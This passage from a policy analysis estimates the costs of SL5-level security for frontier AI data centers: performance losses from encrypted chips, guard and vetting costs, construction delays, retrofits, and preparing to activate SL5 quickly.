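The 34–39% loss in the table has a related cause. Standard software copies each new token back to the main processor while the chip works on the next one. With encryption, the chip had to wait for each copy to finish, until Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate software process. Popular serving programs did not yet include this change by default. Wang and colleagues did not investigate what caused their losses, so better software might recover some of those too.

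The second cause is that the links between chips are encrypted, which cut their bandwidth by 10% to 18%. Operators cannot remove this loss with software, but they can reduce it by arranging the work so that less data crosses the links. Splitting MiniMax-M2.7 across four chips instead of eight halved the loss and still gave 94% of the eight-chip output. Encryption slows training more than inference because chips exchange results constantly during training. The 8-bit training figure may not matter much in practice, since 8-bit training was slower than 16-bit on this setup even without encryption.

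These results may understate the performance loss from SL5. Asad and Grunseid tested only a single server, while frontier training runs spread across thousands of chips. With confidential computing on, their chips could not exchange data directly with the network card, so traffic between servers would have to go through the main processor. In one of their tests, copies between the processor and the chips were 15 to 19 times slower than normal. The loss when training across several servers could be well above 12%.

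Current chips also give less protection than SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, depend on the main processor to help isolate their memory, and that commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack. The design in Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also does not cover flaws in applications or attacks that shut a service down. Nobody can measure the overhead of a fully compliant chip until one exists, and waiting for one also has drawbacks.

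The protections can also interfere with each other. Confidential computing turns off the tools engineers use to measure how long each operation takes on a chip, because an attacker could use them too. Asad and Grunseid needed several software changes to reach their best results, and inside a weight enclave each change would have to be tested and signed.

### RAND's design for inference only

One way to limit these problems is to build facilities that run trained models but do not train them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities of this kind. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but now holds that operators could build this narrower kind of facility with proven technology.

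The design has three main elements:

- **Partitioned systems.** The facility divides its computing into strictly separate parts, so that an attacker who gets into one does not automatically reach the weights in another.
- **One-way data links.** A data diode is a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. If data can enter a part of the system only through a diode, that link cannot carry weights back out.
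- **Formally verified components.** Engineers prove mathematically that critical components, including the rules for passing data between partitions, do what their specification requires. The proof covers every case the specification describes, whereas testing covers only the cases that someone tries.

RAND's summary of the design gives no cost figure. The equipment for the links may be a small part of the total, since formal verification requires scarce specialists and custom engineering costs the same whether an operator builds one facility or twenty. A single pilot would therefore cost more per megawatt than a later series of identical sites.

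RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026) shows how far such restrictions might go. Steve Comer works at RAND, but the paper doesn't present its similar concept as the same design. The facility it describes has no networking and is available only intermittently, so users have to tolerate delays. It might suit an agency that submits a batch of documents and collects the analysis later, but not a chatbot or coding assistant that has to respond in seconds.

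Fixed software may be the more burdensome restriction. Changing a verified component can invalidate its proof, so engineers would have to repeat at least part of the verification. Meanwhile, the rest of the industry keeps improving its serving software and releasing models that may need different code. Asad and Grunseid's software changes on a single B200 cut a loss of more than a third to about 1%. A facility that had fixed its software before those changes would have kept incurring the larger loss until its next approved update.

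Since the design covers only inference, the weights would still need protection wherever a developer trains the model. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, training once dominated spending on computing, but inference and continuing research appear to account for an increasing share. How much inference could move into facilities like RAND's depends on how many users can do without a live connection.

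### What the lost output is worth

An operator can turn a performance loss into money by treating it as equipment that stands idle:

value of idle equipment = share of output lost × cost of the cluster

If security measures reduce a $4 billion cluster's useful output by 5%, the loss is equivalent to idling $200 million of equipment. Restoring that output with extra equipment would cost slightly more, about $211 million, because the new equipment would also lose 5% of its output.

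The next table applies the formula to several of the measured losses. The last column multiplies each loss by $8.5 billion, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of owning and running a 1 GW facility. This assumes that a loss measured on one chip or server would be the same across the whole site.

| Output lost | Where the percentage comes from | Idle share of a $4 billion cluster | Yearly cost at 1 GW |
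|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Inference on four B200s, modified software | $60 million | $130 million |
| 5% | Illustration | $200 million | $425 million |
| 12% | 16-bit training on eight B200s | $480 million | $1.0 billion |
| 17.5% | Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100 | $700 million | $1.5 billion |
| 35% | Inference on one B200, standard software | $1.4 billion | $3.0 billion |

The middle estimate for hardening the building is about $470 million a year per GW, or 5.5% of the yearly cost. Losing more than 5.5% of output would therefore cost more than the walls, shielding and power conditioning combined. Well-tuned inference loses less than that, but the loss was larger in all three training measurements.

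Idle equipment is only a rough measure of harm. An operator with spare capacity might lose nothing, while one turning customers away loses the profit on each sale as well as the use of the chips. The calculation also assumes that every unit of output is equally useful. If code approval slows researchers, the chips may stay fully busy running less valuable experiments, a loss that performance benchmarks don't measure.

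The cost of a complete stoppage is easier to estimate. With Epoch's multiplier for servers, a $4 billion cluster costs about $960 million a year, or $110,000 an hour. If a training run failed and waited six hours for approval of a fix, the delay would waste about $660,000. A security alarm that stopped the cluster for a day would waste $2.6 million. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack. Losses this large give the operator a bad incentive to keep the cluster running while it investigates.

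### Protecting only the most sensitive systems

Much of this loss is avoidable if the strictest rules apply to only a small part of the facility. Thiergart and colleagues designed the weight enclaves with this in mind, and models that pose less risk can run outside them. The loss from encryption then depends on how much of the computing happens inside:

loss for the whole cluster = share of computing inside enclaves × loss inside enclaves

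If computing inside enclaves loses 12% of its capacity, a $4 billion cluster that does 20% of its computing there loses 2.4% overall, equivalent to leaving $96 million of the cluster idle. If it does 80% of its computing in enclaves, it loses 9.6%, or $384 million.

RAND's other recent work fits this approach. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers how to protect research ideas as well as weights. It leaves each organization to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. For systems that need only moderate protection, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that an organization could introduce in stages over six to 12 months. A developer could apply SL5 to its most capable models and SL3 to everything else.

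As with shielded racks, the saving depends on how much of the work is training and running the protected models. At a frontier compute facility, that may be most of the work, so the 80% case is more realistic than the 20% case.

Enclaves limit where operators need encrypted chips, signed code and a cap on outgoing data, but the air gap and the screening of incoming data apply to the whole SL5 network, including the areas where code rules are looser. An operator could avoid these two measures only by moving work off that network, where it would lose access to the protected models.

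The draft lets each developer set the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection. Under a mandate, developers could cut their costs by setting the threshold high. A government that wanted to keep the savings from requiring SL5 for only some models would have to define the threshold itself and revise it as models improve.

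## What guards, vetting and restricted access cost

At a 1 GW facility, a heavy program of guards, escorts, vetting and monitoring would probably cost $25 million to $31 million a year. That is about 3% of the $0.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a facility costs to operate. Slow hiring and restricted research could cost much more, though nobody seems to have measured either.

### One post, five people

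A year has 8,760 hours, and someone has to cover all of them at a post that never closes. An employee who worked 40 hours a week and never took a day off would cover 2,080, so the post would need 4.2 such people. Leave, sickness and training raise the number:

employees per post = 8,760 ÷ hours each employee spends at the post per year

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for Alternate Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactor Proposed Rule* (2024) estimates that a US nuclear plant needs 50 armed responders to keep 10 on duty at all times. That is five people per post, each working about 1,750 hours a year. Elsewhere, the same analysis assumes that a full-time worker works 1,510 hours a year, which would mean 5.8 people per post. The estimates below use five.

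The commission, which regulates US nuclear plants, estimates that each armed responder costs $100,000 a year, so a post costs $500,000 a year. Federal wage data cited by the American Action Forum, a US think tank, lead to a similar figure. The nuclear industry's own security workers earn $50,070 a year in those data, and their supervisors earn $69,360. The commission multiplies wages by 2.4 to cover benefits and overheads, which brings the cost of a security worker to about $120,000 a year. The wage data are out of date, so current wages would give a higher figure.

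Industry estimates are lower. *Security Investments Workshop* (Perkins 2019), a presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's US trade association, reported a survey of seven plants in which the full cost of a post ranged from $285,000 to $450,000 and averaged about $360,000 in 2018 dollars. The American Action Forum's *Security Regulations Pose Economic Challenge for SMRs* estimates that a plant would save about $273,000 a year for each armed responder it no longer had to provide, a figure that probably covers everyone who fills the position. Even after several years of wage growth, $500,000 looks cautiously high.

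### What US nuclear plants spend

Nuclear plants are the most useful comparison because private companies run them and the government requires those companies to resist a violent attack. According to Perkins, the threats US plants have to plan for include trained attackers willing to die, help from an insider, automatic weapons, vehicle bombs and a cyberattack. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* describes armed officers protecting a fenced area around the plant, and locked and alarmed doors inside it protecting the reactor, control room and main alarm stations.

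Most plants have far more than the minimum of 10 armed responders per shift. The American Action Forum cites an estimate of 9,000 security staff at 61 plants, an average of nearly 150 each. SecurityInfoWatch reported that new federal orders in the years after the September 2001 attacks led plants to expand their guard forces by 60%, to 8,000 officers.

Perkins also gives security spending for the whole US fleet, in 2017 dollars:

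| Year | Operating | Capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $768 million | $63 million | $831 million |
| 2010 | $955 million | $787 million | $1,742 million |
| 2017 | $914 million | $232 million | $1,147 million |

The 2017 operating figure comes to $15 million for each of the 61 plants. This is close to the average operating budget in Perkins's survey of member companies, which is about $14 million and appears to be per plant. Staffing accounts for $9.8 million of that budget, training for $2.7 million, support for $1.1 million and drills for $0.4 million. Security made up 5.6% of the plants' operating costs and 4.3% of the total cost of generating electricity.

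Official forecasts of security costs can be far too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cost analysis of a security rule that followed the post-2001 orders estimated that the industry would spend about $116 million up front and $39 million a year after that. From 2009 to 2012, capital spending on security exceeded its 2006–2008 level by about $1.9 billion in total. If most of that increase came from the rule, the commission underestimated the one-time cost by a factor of more than ten. A government that mandates security for AI data centers would have much less experience to base a forecast on.

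### Pricing a guard force for a data center

The table shows the cost of two hypothetical guard forces at $100,000 per person. The modest one has six posts, enough for a gate, an alarm desk and a small patrol. The heavy one has 30 posts, which require about as many guards as a typical US nuclear plant has. The comparison uses the same $0.9 billion operating cost for a 1 GW facility and assumes that a 100 MW facility costs a tenth of that to operate.

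| Guard force | People | Yearly cost | Share of operating cost at 1 GW | Share at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 30 | $3 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| Heavy | 150 | $15 million | 1.7% | 17% |

At $120,000 per person, the totals rise to $3.6 million and $18 million. The security premium is smaller than either total because any large data center already has guards. If an operator would have hired the modest force anyway, mandating the heavy one adds $12 million.

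It is unclear whether a data center needs a guard force as large as a nuclear plant's. Nuclear plants have large forces because an attack could spread radiation over the surrounding area, and the commission's 2024 analysis considers smaller forces for reactor designs that would release less radiation. A data center poses no comparable hazard to the surrounding area. The theft of model weights could do great harm, but a state could steal them over a network or by bribing an employee, which armed guards would not stop.

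Guards are more useful against sabotage, though not against every kind. *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, an April 2026 article from Bloomberg Government, reports that drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March. Some former officials and industry figures it quotes suggest bringing data center security closer to that of nuclear plants, but the article reports no sign that the US administration wanted new requirements.

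A nuclear plant can concentrate its defenses around the reactor and a few other critical areas, but a gigawatt data center may fill several large buildings, each with its own doors and alarms. Technicians also go in and out all day to repair machines. Using nuclear plants as a guide may therefore overestimate how many armed responders a data center needs and underestimate how many people it needs at entrances.

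### Alarm response and local police

According to Thiergart and colleagues' summary, ICD 705 requires a response to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the sensitive material in approved containers whenever the room is empty, and within 5 minutes if the material stays accessible. Operators can't put a running server in a safe, so the 5-minute limit seems more likely to apply to a data hall.

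To meet a limit that short, police would have to start within two miles of the site, assuming the call and getting through the gate take two minutes and the car averages 40 miles per hour. Under the 15-minute limit, they could start almost nine miles away. Most operators subject to the shorter limit would need their own responders, and keeping two on duty at all times would cost about $1 million a year.

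Sites also need staff to monitor alarms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that a second alarm station costs at least $1 million to build and needs about five full-time staff, who cost a total of $500,000 a year. An operator with several sites could spread the cost by monitoring them from one remote station.

Relying on police for the armed response may not save money, judging by research on nuclear plants. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security by Design Light Water Small Modular Reactor* (2026) describes an earlier study that modeled an attack on a hypothetical small reactor defended by offsite responders. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, this required more people than an onsite force, because the attackers could take up good positions inside before the responders arrived. Attackers at a data center might instead want to leave quickly with stolen equipment, but saboteurs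 could use the same tactic.

US nuclear regulators may let plants rely more on police. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would loosen security and drug-testing requirements and save the industry and the commission about $45 million to $52 million a year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, the rule would let owners dismiss their armed responders and depend on local police instead. Edwin Lyman, the group's nuclear safety director, sees the rule as a return to the complacency that preceded 2001. The projected savings are only about 4% of what plants spent on security in 2017, so the commission either expects few owners to replace their responders or has not counted the full saving.

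Police also bear costs. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article by a writer with decades in policing and national security, notes that the department closest to a huge data center may have only a handful of officers. It calls for operators to discuss how they could support training, exercises and specialized equipment. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centers, wants operators and emergency services to agree on common procedures and test them, including whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m.

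The article gives no dollar figures, but the staffing formula also applies to police. Keeping one extra officer on duty around the clock means hiring five. At an assumed $150,000 per officer, that is $750,000 a year, which would be trivial for the operator but a serious expense for a town with 15 officers. If the town pays, the operator's accounts won't show the full cost of the mandate.

### Technicians and escorts

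Under the two-person rule, a repair that needs one technician in an ordinary data center needs two in a red zone. Someone from the top vetting grade must also escort any outside technician throughout the visit. On a strict reading, the outsider doesn't count as one of the two authorized people, so the repair takes three people.

Suppose a 1 GW facility has 100 repair visits a day, each lasting two hours. Adding one person to each visit takes 73,000 hours a year, or about 42 full-time employees. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $6.3 million a year. If outsiders did all the repairs and each visit needed two escorts, the cost would double to about $12.5 million. The number of visits is invented, and the cost rises in proportion to it.

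The draft's wording allows a more expensive interpretation. If "at all times" means that two authorized people must be in every red zone even when there is no work to do, each zone needs two permanent posts, which take ten employees to staff. A campus with eight separate zones would need 80 employees. An operator could reduce that number by combining buildings into fewer zones.

Grouping repairs into fewer visits also saves labor, but it leaves broken machines idle for longer. By Bernstein and Epoch AI's estimates, the computing hardware in one 72-chip rack costs about $2,200 a day to own, while a second technician for two hours costs about $170. Leaving a whole rack idle to save on escorts therefore makes no sense. A single failed chip costs only about $31 a day, so its repair could wait several days for the next visit if the rest of the rack keeps working.

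Escorts can also replace vetting for people who rarely visit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes a similar option for reactor construction, which would let companies escort workers instead of putting them through a drug and alcohol program. If top-grade screening costs an assumed $6,000 and an additional escort costs $86 an hour, screening is cheaper for anyone who spends more than about 70 hours a year inside.

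### Background checks and monitoring

The SL5 draft bases its vetting on a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that applicants for US security clearances fill out. Employers check the answers against sources that private companies can lawfully use. For the top two grades, they also interview the candidate and the candidate's references. They repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest.

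Vetting fees are small compared with the cost of a frontier compute facility. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, with 200 in the top grade and the rest screened every 18 months. It would carry out about 185 top-grade screenings and 533 simpler ones a year. At illustrative prices of $6,000 and $500 each, these would cost $1.4 million a year. If real prices were four times as high, the total would be $5.5 million. If the government did the vetting, its fees would replace these.

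Monitoring between screenings ranges from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits in the lowest grade to close observation of how people use the most sensitive systems in the highest. Staffing a monitoring desk with two analysts around the clock takes ten people and costs $2 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. With the screening, the heavy guard force and the escorts for repair visits, the total is $25 million to $31 million.

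Waiting for approval can cost more than the screening itself:

cost of waiting = people waiting × yearly cost per person × years of delay × share of their work lost

If 200 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year wait six months for vetting and lose half their useful work during that time, the delay costs $25 million. The draft allows provisional access during vetting, with extra safeguards. This would reduce the loss but give people access before their vetting is complete.

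The price difference between government and ordinary cloud regions is another possible measure. Cloud providers keep government regions separate and restrict who may operate them, so the difference in price for the same machine includes some of the cost of vetting and access rules. It would be a poor measure of staffing costs alone, because 1% of the $8.5 billion yearly cost of owning and running 1 GW is $85 million, almost three times the high end of the staffing total. A price gap of even a few percent would therefore have to reflect other factors, such as smaller scale, accreditation, or higher profits from customers with few alternatives.

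### Whether AI companies can work with clearances

The SL5 Task Force does not want to copy the government's system. Its co-lead, Lisa Thiergart (2025), argued in *Security*, a talk given ten months before the SL5 draft appeared, that US clearances take too long to be workable for AI companies. She also argued that strict compartments, which limit people to the information their own task requires, would reduce productivity too much to be practical.

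Citizenship is part of the problem because US clearances normally go only to citizens, and Thiergart believes that AI companies depend on many foreign technical staff they could not replace. The evidence for their number is weak. Her one figure, which she labels informal, describes the ethnic background of one company's staff and does not show how many are US citizens.

Thiergart does not measure the productivity loss either, but even a small loss could exceed the cost of guards. A developer with 1,000 researchers, each costing an assumed $1 million a year, would lose $50 million a year if compartments made them 5% less productive. It would also waste computing time whenever a team repeated an experiment that another team had tried but could not discuss.

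Relaxing the compartments weakens security. In her talk, Thiergart describes research secrets as harder to protect than weights, because a valuable secret may be only a few lines of code. A cap on outgoing data can't stop an employee who remembers the idea. The main defenses are therefore vetting, monitoring and compartments, so a company that gives up strict compartments has to rely more on its vetting.

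Private vetting may be unreliable because a company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with a foreign service. Requiring two people to approve critical operations partly compensates for this, since a spy would need an accomplice, but it doesn't stop someone from passing on what they learn in their ordinary work.

Government clearances have failed too. Aldrich Ames held one at the CIA while he spied for the Soviet Union. A state can also recruit people after they pass their checks, which is an argument for monitoring them continuously, no matter who vetted them.

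Thiergart and colleagues suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information sharing, or new legal authority. Information sharing looks the least disruptive. An agency could check a company's candidates against its own records and warn the company about any who raised concern. In principle, this could cover foreign staff and take less time than a full clearance. The agency would need to be willing to act on secret information about private employees, and a candidate rejected on that basis might have no way to learn why or to challenge the decision.

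## How security requirements delay construction, and what delay costs

A mandate could also delay a data center's opening. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, estimates that a six-month delay would cost a 100 MW US facility about $350 million. That is roughly the middle estimate of the cost of hardening a building of that size. But many new facilities already wait a long time for electricity, and security work that finishes during that wait adds no delay.

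### Where a mandate can add time

A project could first slow down at design approval. A company building a SCIF for the US government needs a completed construction security plan before work starts, according to *How to cross the finish line with your SCIF or SAPF project*, a guide from the SCIF builder Adamo Security. *NAVFAC Washington CM Training* (Cofer and Rau, 2022) lists site security, required inspections and accreditation (formal approval of the finished facility) among the topics US Navy construction managers have to learn. Under the SL5 draft, a company could accredit its own site, which should be quicker than waiting for a government reviewer, but a government might not accept self-accreditation in a mandate.

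Designers also have no final rules, since the SL5 standard and NIST's guidance are both still drafts. If the final rules required shielded rooms where a designer had planned shielded racks, the designer would have to change the floor plan.

Vetting builders and suppliers could also delay construction. If a mandate required government clearances for construction workers, nobody could forecast the wait with much confidence. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found that the office overseeing clearances has no accurate data on how long they take. More than 60% of the 2024 clearance data that GAO reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete. The SL5 draft instead relies on private vetting, which it extends to outside hardware developers. It also requires main contractors to include their security terms in their subcontracts. Much of this vetting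 and contracting can happen during design.

Shielding is harder to fit into the construction schedule. Adamo Security reports that radio-shielding materials have some of the longest delays of any building supplies, and that a design change affecting quantities or specialized parts restarts the wait. The installer then has to show that the shielding works. Thiergart and colleagues would require racks in weight enclaves to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. One badly sealed cable opening could make the shielding fail a test at that standard.

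Accreditation comes at the end of a project because the builder can't finish the paperwork until the building is complete. Adamo Security's impression, from its own experience, is that even the smallest SCIF project rarely takes less than six months from bidding to move-in, including construction. There seems to be no official public record of how long SCIF projects take, and no figure for a secure building the size of a data center, so any estimate of the months a mandate would add is a hypothetical scenario.

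Chips could cause the longest wait. The manufacturer has to include the security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues expect the features to take years to develop. Nvidia announced in 2024 that it would release new chips every year instead of every two years. An operator that missed one generation might therefore wait only a year for the next, provided Nvidia had agreed to add the features.

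A government could avoid this delay by letting facilities open with current chips and upgrade when they next replace them. RAND's inference-only design would also avoid it, because it relies on existing technology.

### When security work delays the opening

The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another, and it determines when a project finishes. Tasks outside that chain can run late without moving the opening date, as long as they don't become the longest chain themselves. For a data center:

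delay from a mandate = time the security work takes − longest other wait (or zero, if the other wait is longer)

Apart from security, the longest wait is usually for electricity. DCC, a data center industry group, told the US Department of Energy that buying electricity is the "pacing challenge" in markets across the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US project takes 18 months from approval to first operation if it starts with its own gas-fired power, and 30 months if it waits for a grid connection. The table applies their estimates to four hypothetical security schedules, each measured from project approval.

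| Security work takes | Delay with on-site power | Delay if waiting for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | None | None |
| 24 months | 6 months ($353 million) | None |
| 30 months | 12 months ($543 million) | None |
| 36 months | 18 months ($877 million) | 6 months ($353 million) |

The dollar figures are for a 100 MW facility and are averages across the two power arrangements, so they are only approximate for either one. Still, the same security rule could cost one operator half a billion dollars and another nothing. Operators that chose on-site power to open early have the most to lose.

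The fastest projects also depend on overlapping stages of work. At a site in Abilene, Texas, builders broke ground ten weeks after the first design meeting, according to Building Design+Construction's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry*. They handed over the first data halls in 11 months and all eight halls of the first two buildings in under 18. Detailed design, purchasing and construction overlapped throughout. Requiring an agency to approve a complete security plan before builders broke ground would prevent much of that overlap.

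Elsewhere, waits for power and equipment may leave more spare time than the table allows, and even a slow security program could fit into them. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, a blog post by the investor Ambition Capital, puts the wait for grid power at four to seven years in many of the main AI markets. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large transformers in North America now take more than two years to arrive on average, and sometimes five.

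Some security work, however, can't be done in the spare time. Testing whether the power equipment hides the computing load, for example, can't start until the electricity is on and some chips are running. Two months of such tests would delay the opening by two months, even after a five-year wait for the grid. The spare time would also shrink if governments sped up grid connections, and security work might then delay sites that it wouldn't have delayed before.

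Large facilities open in stages, which reduces the delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow a year between first operation and full capacity, so an operator could get its first building accredited and running while it finished the others. It would then need to keep the construction crews working nearby out of the operating red zone.

### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a hypothetical 100 MW data center to compare ten countries as places to build. Its owner is a hyperscaler that pays with its own cash and fills the building with Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks. Their main assumptions about its finances are:

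- The facility runs for 12 years, and at the end its owner holds a business worth eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation.
- Chips rent for $10 an hour at first, and the price falls as newer ones come out.
- Customers use 70% of the available chip time.
- The owner replaces the chips every four years.
- Future money loses 6% of its value for each year of waiting, after inflation.

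On these assumptions, the facility is worth about $10 billion over its life, and opening a year late reduces that by $543 million, or about 5.5%. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less ($441 million), and so would losing typical state tax incentives ($338 million).

Most of the loss comes from receiving the facility's income later. At a 6% annual discount rate, delaying $10 billion of value by one year reduces it by about $570 million, close to the published result. In the model, therefore, very little of the income is permanently lost.

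A real delay could be more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put revenue at nearly $200 million a month when the facility first reaches full capacity. If the chips have already arrived and sit idle during inspection, the owner loses the months when they would have earned the most. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so an operator can limit this risk by getting the building accredited before accepting delivery. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think chip makers may start to insist on fixed delivery dates, which would make this harder. They also regard falling behind competitors in training new models as a major cost of opening late, but discounting future income doesn't capture it.

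The estimate could also be too high, because it depends on revenue, which is hard to predict. The $10 price is close to the lowest public hourly rate for renting a GB200, $10.50 in May 2026, and large customers with long contracts pay less. In the model, 5% more revenue makes the facility worth 8.5% more. If the same ratio holds for decreases, 20% less revenue would reduce the facility's value by about a third, and the cost of a one-year delay would fall to around $360 million.

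Evidence of what companies pay to finish sooner is limited. Ambition Capital cites a regulatory filing showing that the data center developer QTS paid $55.1 million to speed up a project by four months, or about $14 million a month. That is well below the Carnegie estimate, but it is only a minimum for what the time was worth to QTS, which presumably expected to gain more than it paid. A smaller project would also gain less from opening early.

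A 100 MW site is now small for frontier compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the finances of a 1 GW facility to be similar, because most costs grow in proportion to computing capacity. On that basis, a one-year delay would cost a 1 GW facility about $5.4 billion.

### Comparing delay with the security premium

Carnegie's estimate of the cost of delay, rounded down to $500 million a year, works out to about $42 million a month. By Epoch AI's figures, a 100 MW facility costs about $4 billion to build and equip, so a 5% security premium is $200 million, or about the cost of five months of delay.

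This calculation assumes that the cost rises evenly with time. In the model it doesn't:

| Length of delay | Loss in the Carnegie model | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $59 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | $59 million |
| 12 months | $543 million | $45 million |
| 18 months | $877 million | $49 million |

The unevenness arises because the model discounts money one year at a time, so a slightly longer delay can move the purchase of billions of dollars' worth of chips into the following year. In the model, this saves the owner money and hides part of the loss. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't think it changes their results much. For short delays, though, $59 million a month seems the better figure, and at that rate a $200 million premium equals the cost of less than three and a half months of delay.

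The next table does the same for the low, middle and high estimates of what hardening adds to a building's cost. The last column interpolates between the points in the Carnegie table.

| Premium for 100 MW | Equivalent delay at $42 million a month | Equivalent delay from the Carnegie table |
|---|---|---|
| $120 million (low) | 3 months | 2 months |
| $200 million (5% of $4 billion) | 5 months | 3.4 months |
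| $360 million (middle) | 9 months | 6 months |
| $720 million (high) | 17 months | 15 months |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the premium, because the Carnegie losses are after tax and the construction costs are before tax. Even so, an operator would do better under a rule that added $200 million to construction without causing delay than under one that added no construction cost but delayed opening by six months. A government that wants to limit the cost of a mandate should therefore care as much about the speed of its reviews as about the price of shielding. Faster permits could also be a valuable reward for operators that comply.

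### Adding security later

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting a facility that is already designed or built, and that some features can't be added later. A shielded enclosure, for example, has to continue under the floor, above the ceiling and around every pipe, and in a working data hall, racks, cables and coolant lines are in the way.

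No public source appears to document the cost of retrofitting an AI data center to SCIF standards. The nearest comparison is protecting buildings from electromagnetic pulses, which also requires metal shielding and power filters. Specialists in that field have put the added cost at 3% to 10% if the protection is part of the original design, and at 10% to more than 30% if it is added later. These rough figures come from another industry, but they suggest that a retrofit costs at least three times as much. If that held for SL5, the middle premium for a 100 MW facility would rise from $360 million to about $1.1 billion.

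Some retrofits might be much cheaper. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the parts for one set of add-on enclosures and sensors would cost less than 1% of the price of the computing cluster. That estimate is based on three weeks of research, leaves out labor, and assumes a different threat from the one SL5 is meant to stop. Low forecasts also deserve caution because US regulators seem to have greatly underestimated the one-time cost of tighter security at working nuclear plants.

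A retrofit also takes computers out of service. Epoch AI estimates that a 100 MW facility costs about $850 million a year to own and run, so shutting it for six months would waste about $425 million. Working on one hall at a time would avoid a complete shutdown, but the total loss would be the same if each hall still closed for six months. The best time to retrofit is probably when the operator is replacing its chips, since many of the racks are coming out anyway.

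### Preparing to activate SL5 within six months

The SL5 Task Force's approach is to do the slow work early and postpone the rest until someone decides that SL5 is necessary. The draft standard allows six months from that decision. Other descriptions of the project are more ambitious. The Institute for Security and Technology's page about the task force gives a goal of three to six months, and its staff profile of Lisa Thiergart gives one to three months.

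A shorter deadline requires more spending in advance. Six months might be enough to vet extra staff, move the model weights, disconnect outside networks and test the result, but it is unlikely to be enough to shield a data hall, since Adamo Security rarely sees even a small SCIF finished in that time. An operator aiming to activate SL5 in six months would therefore need the enclosure, the power conditioning and suitable chips already in place. To do it in one month, the operator would probably also need a full, vetted staff and a building that had already passed its tests.

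The timetable is tight even for new buildings. Based on the Carnegie estimates, a facility approved in October 2026 would open between April 2028 and April 2029. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. A design approved this year without room for shielding would probably miss that date or need a retrofit. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, AI will be able to automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

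If nobody ever activates SL5, most of the money spent on preparation is wasted. For a 100 MW facility, the middle estimate for the building is $360 million, or about $47 million a year over the building's life. Keeping enough people vetted would add a few million dollars a year for a developer with 1,000 employees. Chips might add little to the cost if manufacturers made the security features standard, but any extra charge would recur each time the chips were replaced.

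Whether preparing is worthwhile depends on how likely the operator thinks it is that it will need SL5:

break-even probability = cost of preparing ÷ (cost of a retrofit + cost of the shutdown)

The break-even probability is 24% if preparation costs $360 million, a retrofit costs $1.08 billion and a six-month shutdown costs $425 million. An operator that thinks it is more likely than that to need SL5 would save money on average by preparing. If a retrofit cost no more than building the protection in from the start, the break-even probability would be 46%. These results ignore interest, which favors waiting, and the harm that thieves could do with the weights during a retrofit, which favors preparing.

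Operators have cheaper options than hardening everything. A company could leave space for shielding, strengthen the floor and plan the cable openings without buying the shielding. If this preparation cost a quarter of the middle premium, it would put only $90 million at risk. It would make a later retrofit easier, though the wait for materials would probably rule out activation within six months.

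A developer with several sites could instead prepare one of them fully and plan to move its most sensitive work there. Preparing 100 MW out of 1 GW would cost $360 million at the middle estimate, compared with $3.6 billion for the full 1 GW. The developer would have to be confident that its most capable models could train and run on a tenth of its computing power.

Trials may provide better evidence on timing. According to MATS, an AI safety research program, Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies. The small pilot facilities that Nevo proposes could serve the same purpose. A timed rehearsal at either would show whether six months is realistic before operators spend hundreds of millions of dollars relying on that estimate.

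## How security requirements change where facilities are built

A mandate would add several criteria for choosing a site, most of them cheap to meet compared with the cost of the facility. The expensive one is having enough electricity at one site, because the SL5 draft requires each weight enclave to stay at a single facility. A developer that wanted to train its best model on a gigawatt of chips would need the whole gigawatt there, and electricity is already the hardest thing to get.

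### What makes a site easier to protect

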